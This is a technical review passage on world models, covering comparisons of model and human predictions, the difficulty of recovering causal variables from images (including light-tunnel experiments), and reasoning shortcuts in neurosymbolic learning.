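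Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model on its own sometimes reacted too strongly to a single surprising result. A probabilistic program limits this. Suppose a strong rower wins 80% of races, a weak one wins 30%, and we think both types equally likely. After four wins, the probability that a rower is strong is 98%. If the rower then loses once, it becomes

(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 94%

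The language model sometimes let one loss cancel or even reverse its view of which athlete was faster.

Because both methods used the same language model, knowledge from human text cannot by itself explain why the programs matched people's expectations more closely. But the comparison is not completely even, because only the prompts for writing programs included worked examples, with code, from the other two sports. The system also had trouble inventing concepts that were not in the examples. It often misread statements about time, such as a shoulder injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it code for the order of events. Wong and colleagues add that newer reasoning models would probably do better on their own and might also write better programs.

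The questions were about strength and effort, which were also variables in the programs. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on the shared terms. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same predictions in familiar and unfamiliar terms. A familiar name can also make a wrong prediction look reasonable, for example when a variable named door_open actually tracks the state of a lamp.

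### Human-like is not the same as correct

The athletes in Wong and colleagues' stories are fictional, so there is no true strength to check a model's estimates against, and the estimates can only be scored on how well they agree with people's. Predictions about towers of blocks can also be scored against the right answer, and the two scores differ.

People judged the towers correctly 66% of the time. At that rate, a perfect model would agree with people on only 66 of 100 towers. A model that agreed with people on 90 would rank above the perfect one on a test that measured only agreement, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if it differed only where people were right, to 76%, if it differed only where they were wrong.

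The choice of test cases can hide the difference between a model that copies people and one that follows exact physics. *When it all falls down*, a study of how people judge towers, used only towers for which most people in a pilot study agreed with the simulation. This was reasonable, because it would be unfair to call a sensible judgement under uncertainty an error. But the two kinds of model will look much more alike on towers chosen this way.

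Some human mistakes may come from wrong rules rather than uncertain perception. According to *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, people often wrongly expect an object that has been moving along a curve to keep curving. It attributes such findings to the demands of the experiments, or to habits that generally work well in everyday life. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* describes the errors as real but dependent on context, with people doing worst when the display gives very little information.

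People's assumptions can also stop them from finding out that those assumptions are wrong. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A model with the players' assumptions would have behaved very much like them, but it would have done badly.

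Whether a model's match to human expectations or its accuracy matters more depends on its use. A model should copy a pedestrian's expectations, including the wrong ones, if it is used to anticipate where the pedestrian expects a car to go, but it should be accurate if it is used to decide whether a robot can safely remove a block from a tower.

### How far behind people were general models?

Another way to compare models with people is to let both explore an unfamiliar world and then test what they have learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Players explore each world without rewards and can reset it at any time. They then do one of three tasks: identify the hidden part of a scene from six options, detect when a rule changes, or reach a given arrangement of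 objects.

The researchers tested 517 people and five general models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People scored higher on every type of task and in every world. They also explored differently, with resets and waiting each making up about 12.5% of the different actions they tried, compared with less than 7% combined for every model. Claude never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone might when checking a hypothesis. The models tended to keep to rules they had already inferred, even when they recognised that new observations contradicted those rules.

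About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score as the human score because some participants seemed to make little effort. On a task scored as either right or wrong, the human score is perfect if five of 20 people succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The gap is therefore between models and fairly successful people, not average ones, and its size depends on the percentile chosen.

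The AutumnBench gap also dates from 2025, and general models have since improved quickly on a similar test. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, the games that Zeng and colleagues used to test Schema. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. In September 2026, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the set-up it uses for like-for-like comparisons. AutumnBench has different tasks and scoring, so we can't infer from this rise how much of the AutumnBench gap remains.

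These AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 scores come from general models, not structured ones, so they cannot show whether structure brings predictions closer to people's. Schema's comparison with Claude Code is more relevant because it used the same language model with and without a structured harness. But its score depends on the levels completed and the number of actions taken, so two agents could earn the same score even if only one made the mistakes a person would.

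## Can causal variables be recovered from raw sensor data?

CDL looked for causal links between variables that a simulator supplied. Causal representation learning tries to find both the variables and the links from raw data such as camera images. It usually assumes that some true variables z, such as a block's position and a lamp's brightness, produce each observation o through a fixed process g:

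o = g(z)

Researchers call g the mixing function because a single pixel may depend on several variables. They usually assume that different values of z give different observations, so a perfect encoder could undo g. But the learner has only the observations, not g or z.

### A rotation that leaves every image the same

Let z₁ be the block's position and z₂ the lamp's brightness, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose they are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. We can rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

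u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because the rotation leaves them jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are again independent standard Gaussians.

A decoder can start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and then draw the image with g. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the two pairs of variables can't be told apart from images alone, however many there are. But the pairs mean different things, since raising u₁ by 1 both moves the block by 0.71 and dims the lamp by 0.71. Any other angle of rotation would cause the same problem, except the few that only swap the variables or reverse their signs.

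Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem affects any two or more independent variables with a probability density, not only Gaussians. There are always infinitely many alternative sets of variables that have exactly the same distribution but in which each variable depends on all the original ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, concludes that an encoder that separates either the original variables or one of these alternative sets must mix the other.

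To build an alternative set of variables, we convert each variable to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.80 and 0.50 become 0.84 and 0 on the Gaussian scale. After the rotation both values are 0.595, which converts back to 0.72.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning the variables from observations alone is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, training methods enforced the properties that their loss functions encouraged, but picking out the models with well-separated variables seemed impossible without supervision.

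Adding causal links does not remove the ambiguity. In the earlier sensor example, a push of strength X1 makes a block slide a distance Y = 2·X1 + N, where N is noise. Another model could use X1 and N as its variables and have the decoder compute Y. It would produce the same images, but the distance would not be one of its variables.

### What counts as recovering a variable

Even a successful learner cannot find out from images that one of its outputs has the name "brightness" or that people measure another in metres. Researchers therefore count the variables as recovered if each one appears in a separate output, in any order and on any scale. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, write this as

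ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(zᵢ) for every i

Here ẑ is the estimate, π is a reordering and each φᵢ is a smooth, invertible function of a single variable. Under some guarantees, φᵢ can only rescale and shift the variable, as in converting metres to centimetres. Under others, it can also change the scale nonlinearly, as in taking a logarithm. A model that outputs brightness with the sign reversed, followed by position in centimetres, has recovered both variables, while one that outputs u₁ and u₂ has recovered neither.

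A weaker goal is to recover a group of variables, called a block, without separating its members. For example, two outputs might together give an object's position on the floor along axes tilted relative to the walls. The outputs contain nothing about a lamp in the same scene, but neither one alone gives the object's distance from a wall.

After recovery in this sense, a person still has to name each output and find its scale before the variables are grounded. A small number of labelled images may be enough for this.

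### How interventions help

Suppose that, in a second set of images, someone has turned up the lamp, which shifts the average of z₂ from 0 to 2. Let p be the original density of the variables and q the new one. Then

log [q(z) / p(z)] = 2·z₂ − 2

This expression rises by 2 for each unit of brightness and does not depend on position. In the rotated variables, it falls by 1.41 for each unit of u₁ and rises by 1.41 for each unit of u₂, so the change to the lamp shows up in both. A learner can search for a set of variables where each intervention shows up in only one variable. Acartürk and colleagues estimate the ratio q/p by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart.

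Causal links between variables complicate recovery. If the lamp's brightness depends on the block's position, the lamp's mechanism involves both variables, so comparing data from before and after the mechanism changes can give a difference that depends on both. Some methods therefore compare two different interventions on each variable. Both interventions cut the variable off from its causes, so the difference between them depends only on that variable.

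These requirements are demanding. According to Acartürk and colleagues, the closest guarantees for general nonlinear models need two distinct interventions of this kind for every variable, each acting on that variable alone, as well as independent images and the correct number of variables. Researchers can relax the conditions on interventions if they assume more about the model. For linear causal models, *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves that having as many environments as variables is enough if the environments differ sufficiently, although some ambiguity remains.

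A robot can produce some interventions itself. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) describes a model that trains on pairs of actions and resulting measurements, and links each action to the variables it affects. However, a push usually moves both the gripper and the block, and the robot cannot change the floor's friction.

### Shared views and labelled sequences

A second family of methods uses several views of the same scene. Suppose a camera records the block and the lamp, while a light meter responds only to the lamp. We train one encoder for each view so that both produce the same output. The two views share only the lamp's brightness, so the matching output should contain that and nothing else. As with LeWorldModel, the training must also keep the outputs spread out. If the views share several variables, the method is usually guaranteed to recover them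 only as a group, without separating them from one another.

*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) tests a looser version, in which the variables behind two rendered images are related but not identical. Each variable in the second image was roughly 0.9 times its value in the first, plus noise. The method consistently recovered most of the variables, although the results depended on how the spread of the outputs was measured during training.

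The third family learns from sequences with a record of which variable someone changed at each step, but not necessarily its new value. If the lamp's brightness is usually predictable from the previous frame, it becomes unpredictable at exactly the steps marked "lamp". The parts of the learned vector that become unpredictable at those steps should therefore represent the lamp.

### A tunnel with five known inputs

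To test these methods outside simulations, researchers need real images and the true values of the variables that produced them. Because these values are hard to obtain, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) relies on synthetic images. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, a camera and two rotating polarising filters. The methods have to recover five variables, all set by a computer: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂.

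The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except where the image is overexposed. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small leak. If we ignore the leak, filters at 0° and 60° let through a quarter as much light as aligned filters, but so do filters at 20° and 80°. The dimming therefore depends only on the difference between the angles. To find the individual angles, an encoder has to use the reflections from the filter frames, which form a halo around the edge of the image.

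Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain enough information to recover all five inputs by training a small neural network to predict them. They trained it on 5,000 labelled images and tested it on 500 others. Its R², the share of the variation in the inputs that it explained, was 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another. The methods being evaluated had to find the variables without labels.

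As a control, the researchers built a simulator that produces noise-free synthetic images and sensor readings from the same five inputs. They then ran one method from each of the three families on real and synthetic data, choosing the methods partly because they had usable code.

### What the three methods recovered

The method from the intervention family was Contrastive CRL. It assumes a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, so Gamella and colleagues drew the five inputs from such a model. They recorded 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 under each of five interventions. Each intervention shifted the average of one input.

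They scored the result by matching each learned variable with a different input to maximise the average absolute correlation. The average was 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on synthetic ones. Perfect recovery of the three LED settings alone would have given a score of at least 0.6 on the real images, so the method failed even on the inputs with the simplest effect on the image. It also produced very different causal graphs on the real images when the researchers restarted it with new random values.

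For the method based on several views, they divided the tunnel's outputs into four views. The first is the camera images, which depend on all five inputs. The second combines the current drawn by the LEDs with readings from two light sensors in front of or between the filters, so it depends only on the LED settings. The third and fourth are readings of the two filter angles.

The method recovered the LED settings fairly well by comparing images with light readings. With one of the training settings the researchers tried, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. When they paired the images with the angle readings, R² was only 0.38 for each angle. The image encoder failed in this case. The encoders for the angle readings worked, but their task was easy because those readings are almost exact copies of the inputs. Real and synthetic data gave similar results.

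The researchers trained CITRIS, the method for sequences, on 80,000 consecutive steps. The red setting wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. At 70% of steps, the researchers set one randomly chosen input to a random value and supplied CITRIS with a label identifying that input. An ideal result would have an R² of 1 between each input and its assigned group of learned variables, and 0 for every other pair.

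| Measurement | Ideal | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: average correlation with the inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the assigned input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with another input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

In the graph scores, an arrow in the wrong direction counts as two errors.

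### Why did they fail?

Contrastive CRL does much worse on real images than on synthetic ones, which suggests that something about real images makes it fail. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera adds its own noise. The method has to detect how interventions change the distribution of the variables, and noise could hide those changes.

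Noise is a plausible explanation, but the simulator also smooths out some of the fine reflections from the filter frames, which are the clue to the individual angles. Adding realistic noise to the synthetic images would show how much of the drop comes from noise alone.

Noise cannot explain the other two failures, because those methods did about as badly on clean synthetic data. The image encoder in the view-based method was capable of the task, since the same network predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels. But training it to agree with the angle readings did not lead it to the right solution. The cause of CITRIS's failure is less clear. Gamella and colleagues suggest that a fault in one of its many components could have disrupted the rest.

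The researchers tried to rule out errors in their own code by rerunning experiments from the original papers and consulting the developers of two of the methods. They also tried many training settings, but none of the 54 combinations they tested for Contrastive CRL scored above 0.36, and the best average R² for CITRIS was 0.19. They could not rule out that a different network or more data would have made CITRIS or the method based on views work.

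The test also covers less than its title suggests. Software chose the inputs according to a causal model that the researchers wrote, so the causal structure was synthetic. Only the step from inputs to images was real, so the test does not show whether real causes satisfy these methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues add that if a method fails in such a simple system, it will probably fail in more complicated ones, but that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. They tested only one method from each family, so other methods may do better.

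Gamella and colleagues revised the paper after discussions with Locatello and others. They clarified that different inputs do produce different images, and corrected a statement about the score for the method based on views. They also changed the conference abstract's claim that all the methods "fail to recover" the variables to "fail to consistently recover", which better fits the partial success with the LED settings.

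### Later tests

Some later studies use data from the tunnel but don't try to find variables in images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict a light reading from known LED settings. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) applies a method for finding causal graphs to measurements that each contain the three LED settings and seven sensor readings, without being given the variable that each intervention targeted. From 40,000 measurements, the method found all 21 physical links between LEDs and sensors and both links that the experimenters had programmed between the LEDs, along with four false ones. The set-up differs from the one for Contrastive CRL, but the result suggests that finding the graph is much easier once someone supplies the variables.

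Acartürk and colleagues tried to recover the six joint angles of a robot arm from simulated images taken from two sides. When the data met all the conditions for a full guarantee, the typical error ranged from 7° for the best joint to 27° for the worst. The supervised model RoboPEPP did better on four of the six joints when trained with labels for 5% of the dataset, or about 6,500 poses. With labels for every pose, its errors were between 2° and 6°.

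The method used no labels in training, but it needed a separate set of 1,000 labelled poses to convert its outputs into angles. RoboPEPP did worse on every joint when it had labels for only 1% of the dataset, or about 1,300 poses. The conversion fits just a scale and an offset for each joint, so it might have worked with far fewer labels.

The researchers then used videos of the arm moving towards different positions. Each intervention mainly affected one joint but moved the others too, which breaks the conditions for the guarantee. They therefore aimed only to collect the information about the joints into one block of the model's outputs. When the model output 32 numbers, this block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when they trained the model only to reconstruct images. All 32 numbers together explained 67%, down from 77%. The block may also mix the six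 angles, in which case a person could not read the elbow's angle from any one number.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CausalVerse* that applying the theory remains difficult, especially when images are visually complex. Their benchmark contains about 200,000 realistic simulated images, as well as videos, of people, robots, traffic and physical processes. In *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, one of the universities behind the benchmark, Guangyi Chen says that the resolution of objects proved critical. This matters for a world model because a small object, such as a door latch, may cover only a few pixels yet determine what happens next.

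### When labels are the easier option

None of these experiments recovers a full set of causal variables from real camera images without labels. The tunnel's supervised network recovered the full set using 5,000 labelled images. Gamella and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because the other methods have to solve a harder problem, but that difference may not matter to someone who only needs a working encoder.

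In a laboratory, there is often little reason to avoid labels. When a person or machine sets a lamp to a new level, that level is usually known, so the experiment can supply a label as well as an intervention. Methods without labels are more useful when we know what someone changed but not the resulting value, or when a camera has to track a robot that cannot report its joint angles.

Interventions are still needed even when the variables are labelled. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on simulated images labelled with the name and value of every variable, then used interventions with known values to correct its scale. In a controlled test with dominoes, 1,800 records of further interventions were enough to find the true causal graph, while the same number of extra observations left six links without a direction. The complete system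 found the correct graph in two of eight tasks, but its graph for a task with a spring had nine errors.

Some causal questions can also be answered without recovering the variables perfectly. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats a learned variable as a measuring instrument and assesses whether it is good enough for a particular causal question. It applies this test to simulations and to real video from ecology. Suppose we want to know whether a carpet shortens a block's slide. A learned variable that stretches the distance scale unevenly can still show that every slide on the carpet was shorter, though not by how many centimetres. A variable that mixes distance with brightness could give the wrong answer if someone also turned up the lamp when they laid the carpet.

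## Can a model be right with the wrong symbols, and do known rules prevent it?

Labelling every variable in every image is slow and expensive, so many designers of neurosymbolic systems label only the final answer, such as whether a car should stop, and write rules that derive it from named symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Training adjusts the encoder until its symbols lead to the right answers. Methods that recover causal variables from raw data have no such names or rules to narrow the search.

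However, this kind of training can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches the right answers using the wrong symbols. The tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) shows that shortcuts can exist even when the rules are correct and complete and the training labels contain no errors.

### A car with two reasons to stop

In their main example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An encoder turns an image from the car's camera into two symbols, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes the answer:

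stop = pedestrian or red light

The training images are labelled "stop" or "go", but not "red light" or "pedestrian". Suppose the encoder swaps these two symbols, outputting "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light. The car still stops in exactly the right scenes, because the rule treats the two symbols alike.

The swap is only one of many shortcuts. To count them, we list the symbols that give the right answer in each scene:

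| True scene | Right answer | Symbols that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

A flexible encoder can use any of the three options in each of the three stop scenes, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. In general, if M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of M^M to the count. If a stop sign were added as a third reason to stop, seven of the eight combinations would lead to "stop", and the count would rise to 7⁷ = 823,543.

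More data would not help, because the count already assumes that the training set includes all four scenes. By contrast, an image of an open door with the lamp off would have exposed the encoder that followed the lamp instead of the door. A test on new images would not reveal the problem with the car's model either if it checked only whether the car stops.

### When the rule changes

A shortcut does no harm if the model only has to give the right answer under the original rule, but it can cause errors when someone reuses the symbols with a different rule. Suppose the car moves to a road where the traffic lights apply only to trams, so it should stop only for pedestrians. Its engineers replace the rule and keep the encoder. If the encoder swaps the symbols for pedestrians and red lights, the car drives on when a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light. It also stops at red lights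 when nobody is crossing.

All 27 assignments gave the right answer throughout training, but only four do so in every scene under the new rule. The scene with only a red light must now give pedestrian = 0, which leaves one of its three options. Each of the two scenes with a pedestrian must give pedestrian = 1, which leaves two options, so 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 assignments remain.

Marconato and colleagues give a similar example with an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. They also point out that shortcuts undermine explanations and formal checks. The car's explanation for stopping might be a red light when the actual cause was a child. A proof that the car stops whenever pedestrian = 1 doesn't guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if the symbol is wrong.

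### What determines the number of shortcuts?

The number depends on the rules, the range of scenes in the training data, the training loss and the functions the encoder can express.

Rules prevent shortcuts when they give every combination of symbols a different answer. If the answer were 2 × pedestrian + red light, the four scenes would give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each answer would determine both symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose each image shows two dials with positions 0 to 3, and the label is the difference between them modulo 4. A model that reads every dial one position too high, with 3 read as 0, still gets every label right.

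Handwritten digits show how training data can rule out wrong readings. Suppose a network reads one digit at a time and the labels give only the sum of each pair. One training example is a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and the other is a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the data. A third example, two 5s labelled 10, fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, which leaves six ways. A fourth, a 5 and a 3 labelled 8, fixes the readings of 3 and 2.

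When a count like this reaches one, an encoder that fits the answers perfectly must assign every symbol correctly in the kinds of scene that occur in training, by a theorem that Marconato and colleagues review. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a form of reasoning that never gains from mixing symbols with different answers. Standard probabilistic logic meets the second condition.

With limited data, a model can make small errors in its answers but larger errors in its symbols. One result in the literature applies to rules that meet a certain condition and a network that reads k objects separately. It gives a bound on the symbol error that grows with the kth root of the answer error. When the task is to add two digits, a 1% error in the sums could accompany an error of around 10% in the digits, up to a constant factor.

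### Remedies and their costs

Each of the main remedies changes one of these four things. The last column of the table shows each remedy applied to the car, which starts with 27 assignments.

| Remedy | Cost or limit | Assignments left for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | People may have to label every combination | 9 after labelling scenes with only a pedestrian, 1 after labelling all three kinds of stop scene |
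| Add a task that uses the same symbols | It needs its own labels, and a suitable task may be hard to find | 4 after adding "stop only for pedestrians" |
| Add rules | This takes expertise, and there may be no true rule to add | Depends on the rule |
| Reconstruct the image from the symbols | This needs a decoder and is difficult with real scenes | 6 |
| Process each object separately | The system must first locate the objects | 1 |

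Reconstruction requires a different output for each scene, so it rules out encoders that give the same symbols for a pedestrian and a red light. But it allows all 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 one-to-one assignments, including the swap. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar images the same symbols and different images different ones. It has much the same strength and weakness as reconstruction, and is easier to train but comes with no guarantee.

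Processing objects separately works well for the car. If one network receives only the part of the image with people, and another only the part with traffic lights, a pedestrian cannot activate the red-light symbol. But someone has to build a detector that finds these parts and sends each to the right network, and building it already requires solving much of the grounding problem.

An extra task helps only if it breaks the remaining symmetries. For the two original pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product as well as the sum. Four readings fit both tasks, not just the intended one as they state, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. For example, swapping 4 and 5 throughout still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Also asking whether the first digit is larger would leave only the intended reading.

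Adding a rule doesn't require new labels. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would stop the encoder from reporting a red light when the scene contains a pedestrian beside a green light, provided that it recognises green lights. In the digit task, however, any edit to the rule of addition would change what addition means.

Several methods try to reduce shortcuts using very few labels. Prototype methods compare each image with a few labelled examples. If the concepts form well-separated clusters in the network's internal vectors, these examples can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses only one labelled example per concept. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change the architecture, matching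 each network output to exactly one logical statement. They report significantly fewer shortcuts than earlier methods on variants of the digit task.

Most of the successes come from digits and simple geometric scenes. Of the ten remedies that Marconato and colleagues compare, only four had results on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images. None of those four, not even labelling the symbols, removed all the shortcuts.

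### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

When no remedy is practical, it may still be possible to identify which symbols are unreliable. A method called bears trains an ensemble of encoders to solve the task in different ways. If about half of them swap pedestrians and red lights, their average output for an image with only a pedestrian would be about 50% for each symbol. Their outputs for green lights, which are not ambiguous, would match. The method does not correct the symbols, but a person can use these differences to decide which ones to label first. Five to ten encoders have been enough in practice.

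A single encoder of the usual kind cannot express this uncertainty because it gives each symbol a separate probability. If each symbol has a probability of 50%, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the predicted probability that the car should stop is only 75%. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the encoder towards one confident assignment, whether or not it is correct.

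### Do rules about time help?

The car's rule covers a single image, while a world model also has actions and later images to learn from. These can break symmetries, but don't always. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going through a door, while avoiding lava. If the agent can collect the two items in either order, an encoder can swap "pickaxe" and "gem" without affecting the reward for any route.

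Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, used two grid games to test a favourable case in which the designer supplies a complete set of rules. In their Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWMs), the rules are fixed and only the encoder learns. In the first game, Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge. In the second, Two Rooms, it must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room. In the hardest version of Two Rooms, it must also avoid lava.

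The parts of the model are as follows:

- **Symbols.** For every cell and every concept, the encoder outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Two Rooms has 9 × 15 cells and six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door), which makes 810 numbers per image.
- **Transition rules.** These compute the next state from the current state and the action. One rule moves the agent by one cell unless a wall or a closed door is in the way.
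- **Constraints.** These hold in every trajectory. For example, there is always exactly one agent.
- **Labels.** Each trajectory has up to 40 actions but only three yes-or-no labels in the hardest version of Two Rooms: whether the agent ever reaches the goal, whether it ever steps on lava, and whether the door ever opens.

To train the encoder with these rules, the method calculates with partial truth, as iLTN did with logic puzzles, but uses different formulas. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Suppose that in three successive images the statement "the agent is at the goal" has truth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then "the agent eventually reaches the goal" has truth

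1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784

If the trajectory's label is "yes", the loss is −ln 0.784 = 0.24. If it is "no", the loss is −ln 0.216 = 1.53.

The full training loss has four terms:

loss = label loss + constraint loss + prediction loss − λ × entropy

The label loss compares the three statements with their labels, as in the example. The constraint loss rises when the symbols violate a constraint. The prediction loss applies the transition rules to one image's symbols and compares the result with the encoder's output for the next image. The entropy term rewards truth values near 0.5, which keeps the encoder's outputs from moving close to 0 or 1 too early. Its weight λ falls to zero halfway through training.

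### Finding the button without a label

None of the three labels directly concerns the button, but the encoder can still learn what a button looks like because one constraint links the button to the door. If the door is still closed one step after a move but open two steps after it, the agent has just moved onto the button.

Suppose the encoder already recognises the agent and the door, and the agent moves right and the door opens. The constraint then becomes more true if the encoder gives a high value for "button" to the cell on the agent's right. The same small network processes every cell separately, so it learns to recognise that cell's pattern of pixels in any position.

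This design also uses separate processing, one of the remedies for shortcuts. The encoder cannot use one part of the image to decide what is in another, so the method's success does not come from the rules alone.

### Why the method blocks part of the gradient

Many of the constraints have the form "if A, then B". For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the next cell is not the door, then the next cell is a wall. With partial truth, the whole statement has the value

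1 − a × (1 − b)

where a is the truth of the premise and b is the truth of the conclusion. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the value is 0.44. Training can increase it by raising b, the truth of "wall". But it can also do so by lowering a, which includes the truth of "the agent is here". Raising b by 0.1 increases the value to 0.52, and lowering a by 0.1 increases it to 0.51, so the two changes are almost equally attractive.

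If a falls to 0, the constraint is satisfied whatever b is, so an encoder could satisfy many constraints at once by never detecting the agent. This would violate the constraint that there is exactly one agent, but training adjusts the encoder in small steps and can get stuck before reaching a better solution. Andreoni and colleagues therefore treat the premise as a fixed number when they calculate the gradient of such a constraint. The constraint can then change the symbol for the wall but not the evidence for it.

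### Did the encoder learn the right symbols?

Andreoni and colleagues compared the symbols with the true state using F1, which combines the share of the encoder's detections that are correct with the share of true instances it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 over all concepts in the hardest version of Two Rooms, after training on 3,200 trajectories.

| Model | Current image | After a 40-step rollout |
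|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM without blocked gradients | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CGWM without the entropy term | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| CGWM trained with Gödel logic | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel with a probe | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With only 50 trajectories (150 yes-or-no labels), CGWM still scored 0.98. In Ice Slider, it scored 1.00 with every amount of training data.

Its perfect rollouts are less impressive than they look because the model applies the game's true rules, so once the first state is right, all the predicted states must be right too. LeWorldModel had to learn the rules from data, and its errors grew with each step. Its score on the agent and the door, the two things that change during an episode, fell to 0.86 after 40 steps, or to 0.57 when it had trained on only 50 trajectories.

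The versions without blocked gradients or the entropy term had the same rules and labels as the full method but did much worse. Marconato and colleagues' theory concerns encoders that fit the training data perfectly with the wrong symbols, but most of the failed runs here never fitted the data. In Ice Slider, seven of the ten runs without the entropy term satisfied the constraints after training on 3,200 trajectories, and all seven had perfect symbols. The other three got stuck at a high loss, which a developer could notice without symbol labels.

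These results suggest that the complete rules leave few or no shortcuts in Ice Slider for this kind of encoder. They do not prove it, because Andreoni and colleagues did not count the possible assignments.

### Why did the other ways of using the rules fail?

In Gödel logic, the truth value of "a and b" is the minimum of the two truth values instead of their product, and that of "a or b" is the maximum. This makes training difficult because a minimum or maximum usually depends on only one of its inputs. In Two Rooms, "the agent eventually reaches the goal" combines up to 41 images × 135 cells = 5,535 cases in which the agent and the goal might coincide. The gradient reaches just one of these cases with Gödel logic, but all of them with multiplication.

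Andreoni and colleagues adapted NeSy-MM, an earlier neurosymbolic model, to their task, with the same rules, trajectory labels and type of encoder as CGWM. NeSy-MM draws 100 definite states from the encoder's probabilities instead of calculating with partial truth. It applies the rules to each state and checks whether the constraints and labels hold, then estimates how to change the encoder to make them more likely to hold.

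The result shows that a complete set of rules does not guarantee correct symbols if the training method uses them poorly. It is weaker evidence that partial truth is better than sampling. CGWM scored below NeSy-MM when either the blocked gradients or the entropy term was removed, and other training aids might also improve NeSy-MM.

In Ice Slider, NeSy-MM's predictions also became more accurate despite starting from wrong symbols. After training on 50 trajectories, its encoder scored 0.20 for the agent's position, but the score rose to 0.49 after ten predicted moves. An agent that slides until it hits something will stop in the same cell from many starting points. If the encoder places the agent two cells too far to the left, a slide to the right can cancel the error. Someone who checked only the later predictions would overestimate how well the encoder works.

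### Replacing the rules for the door

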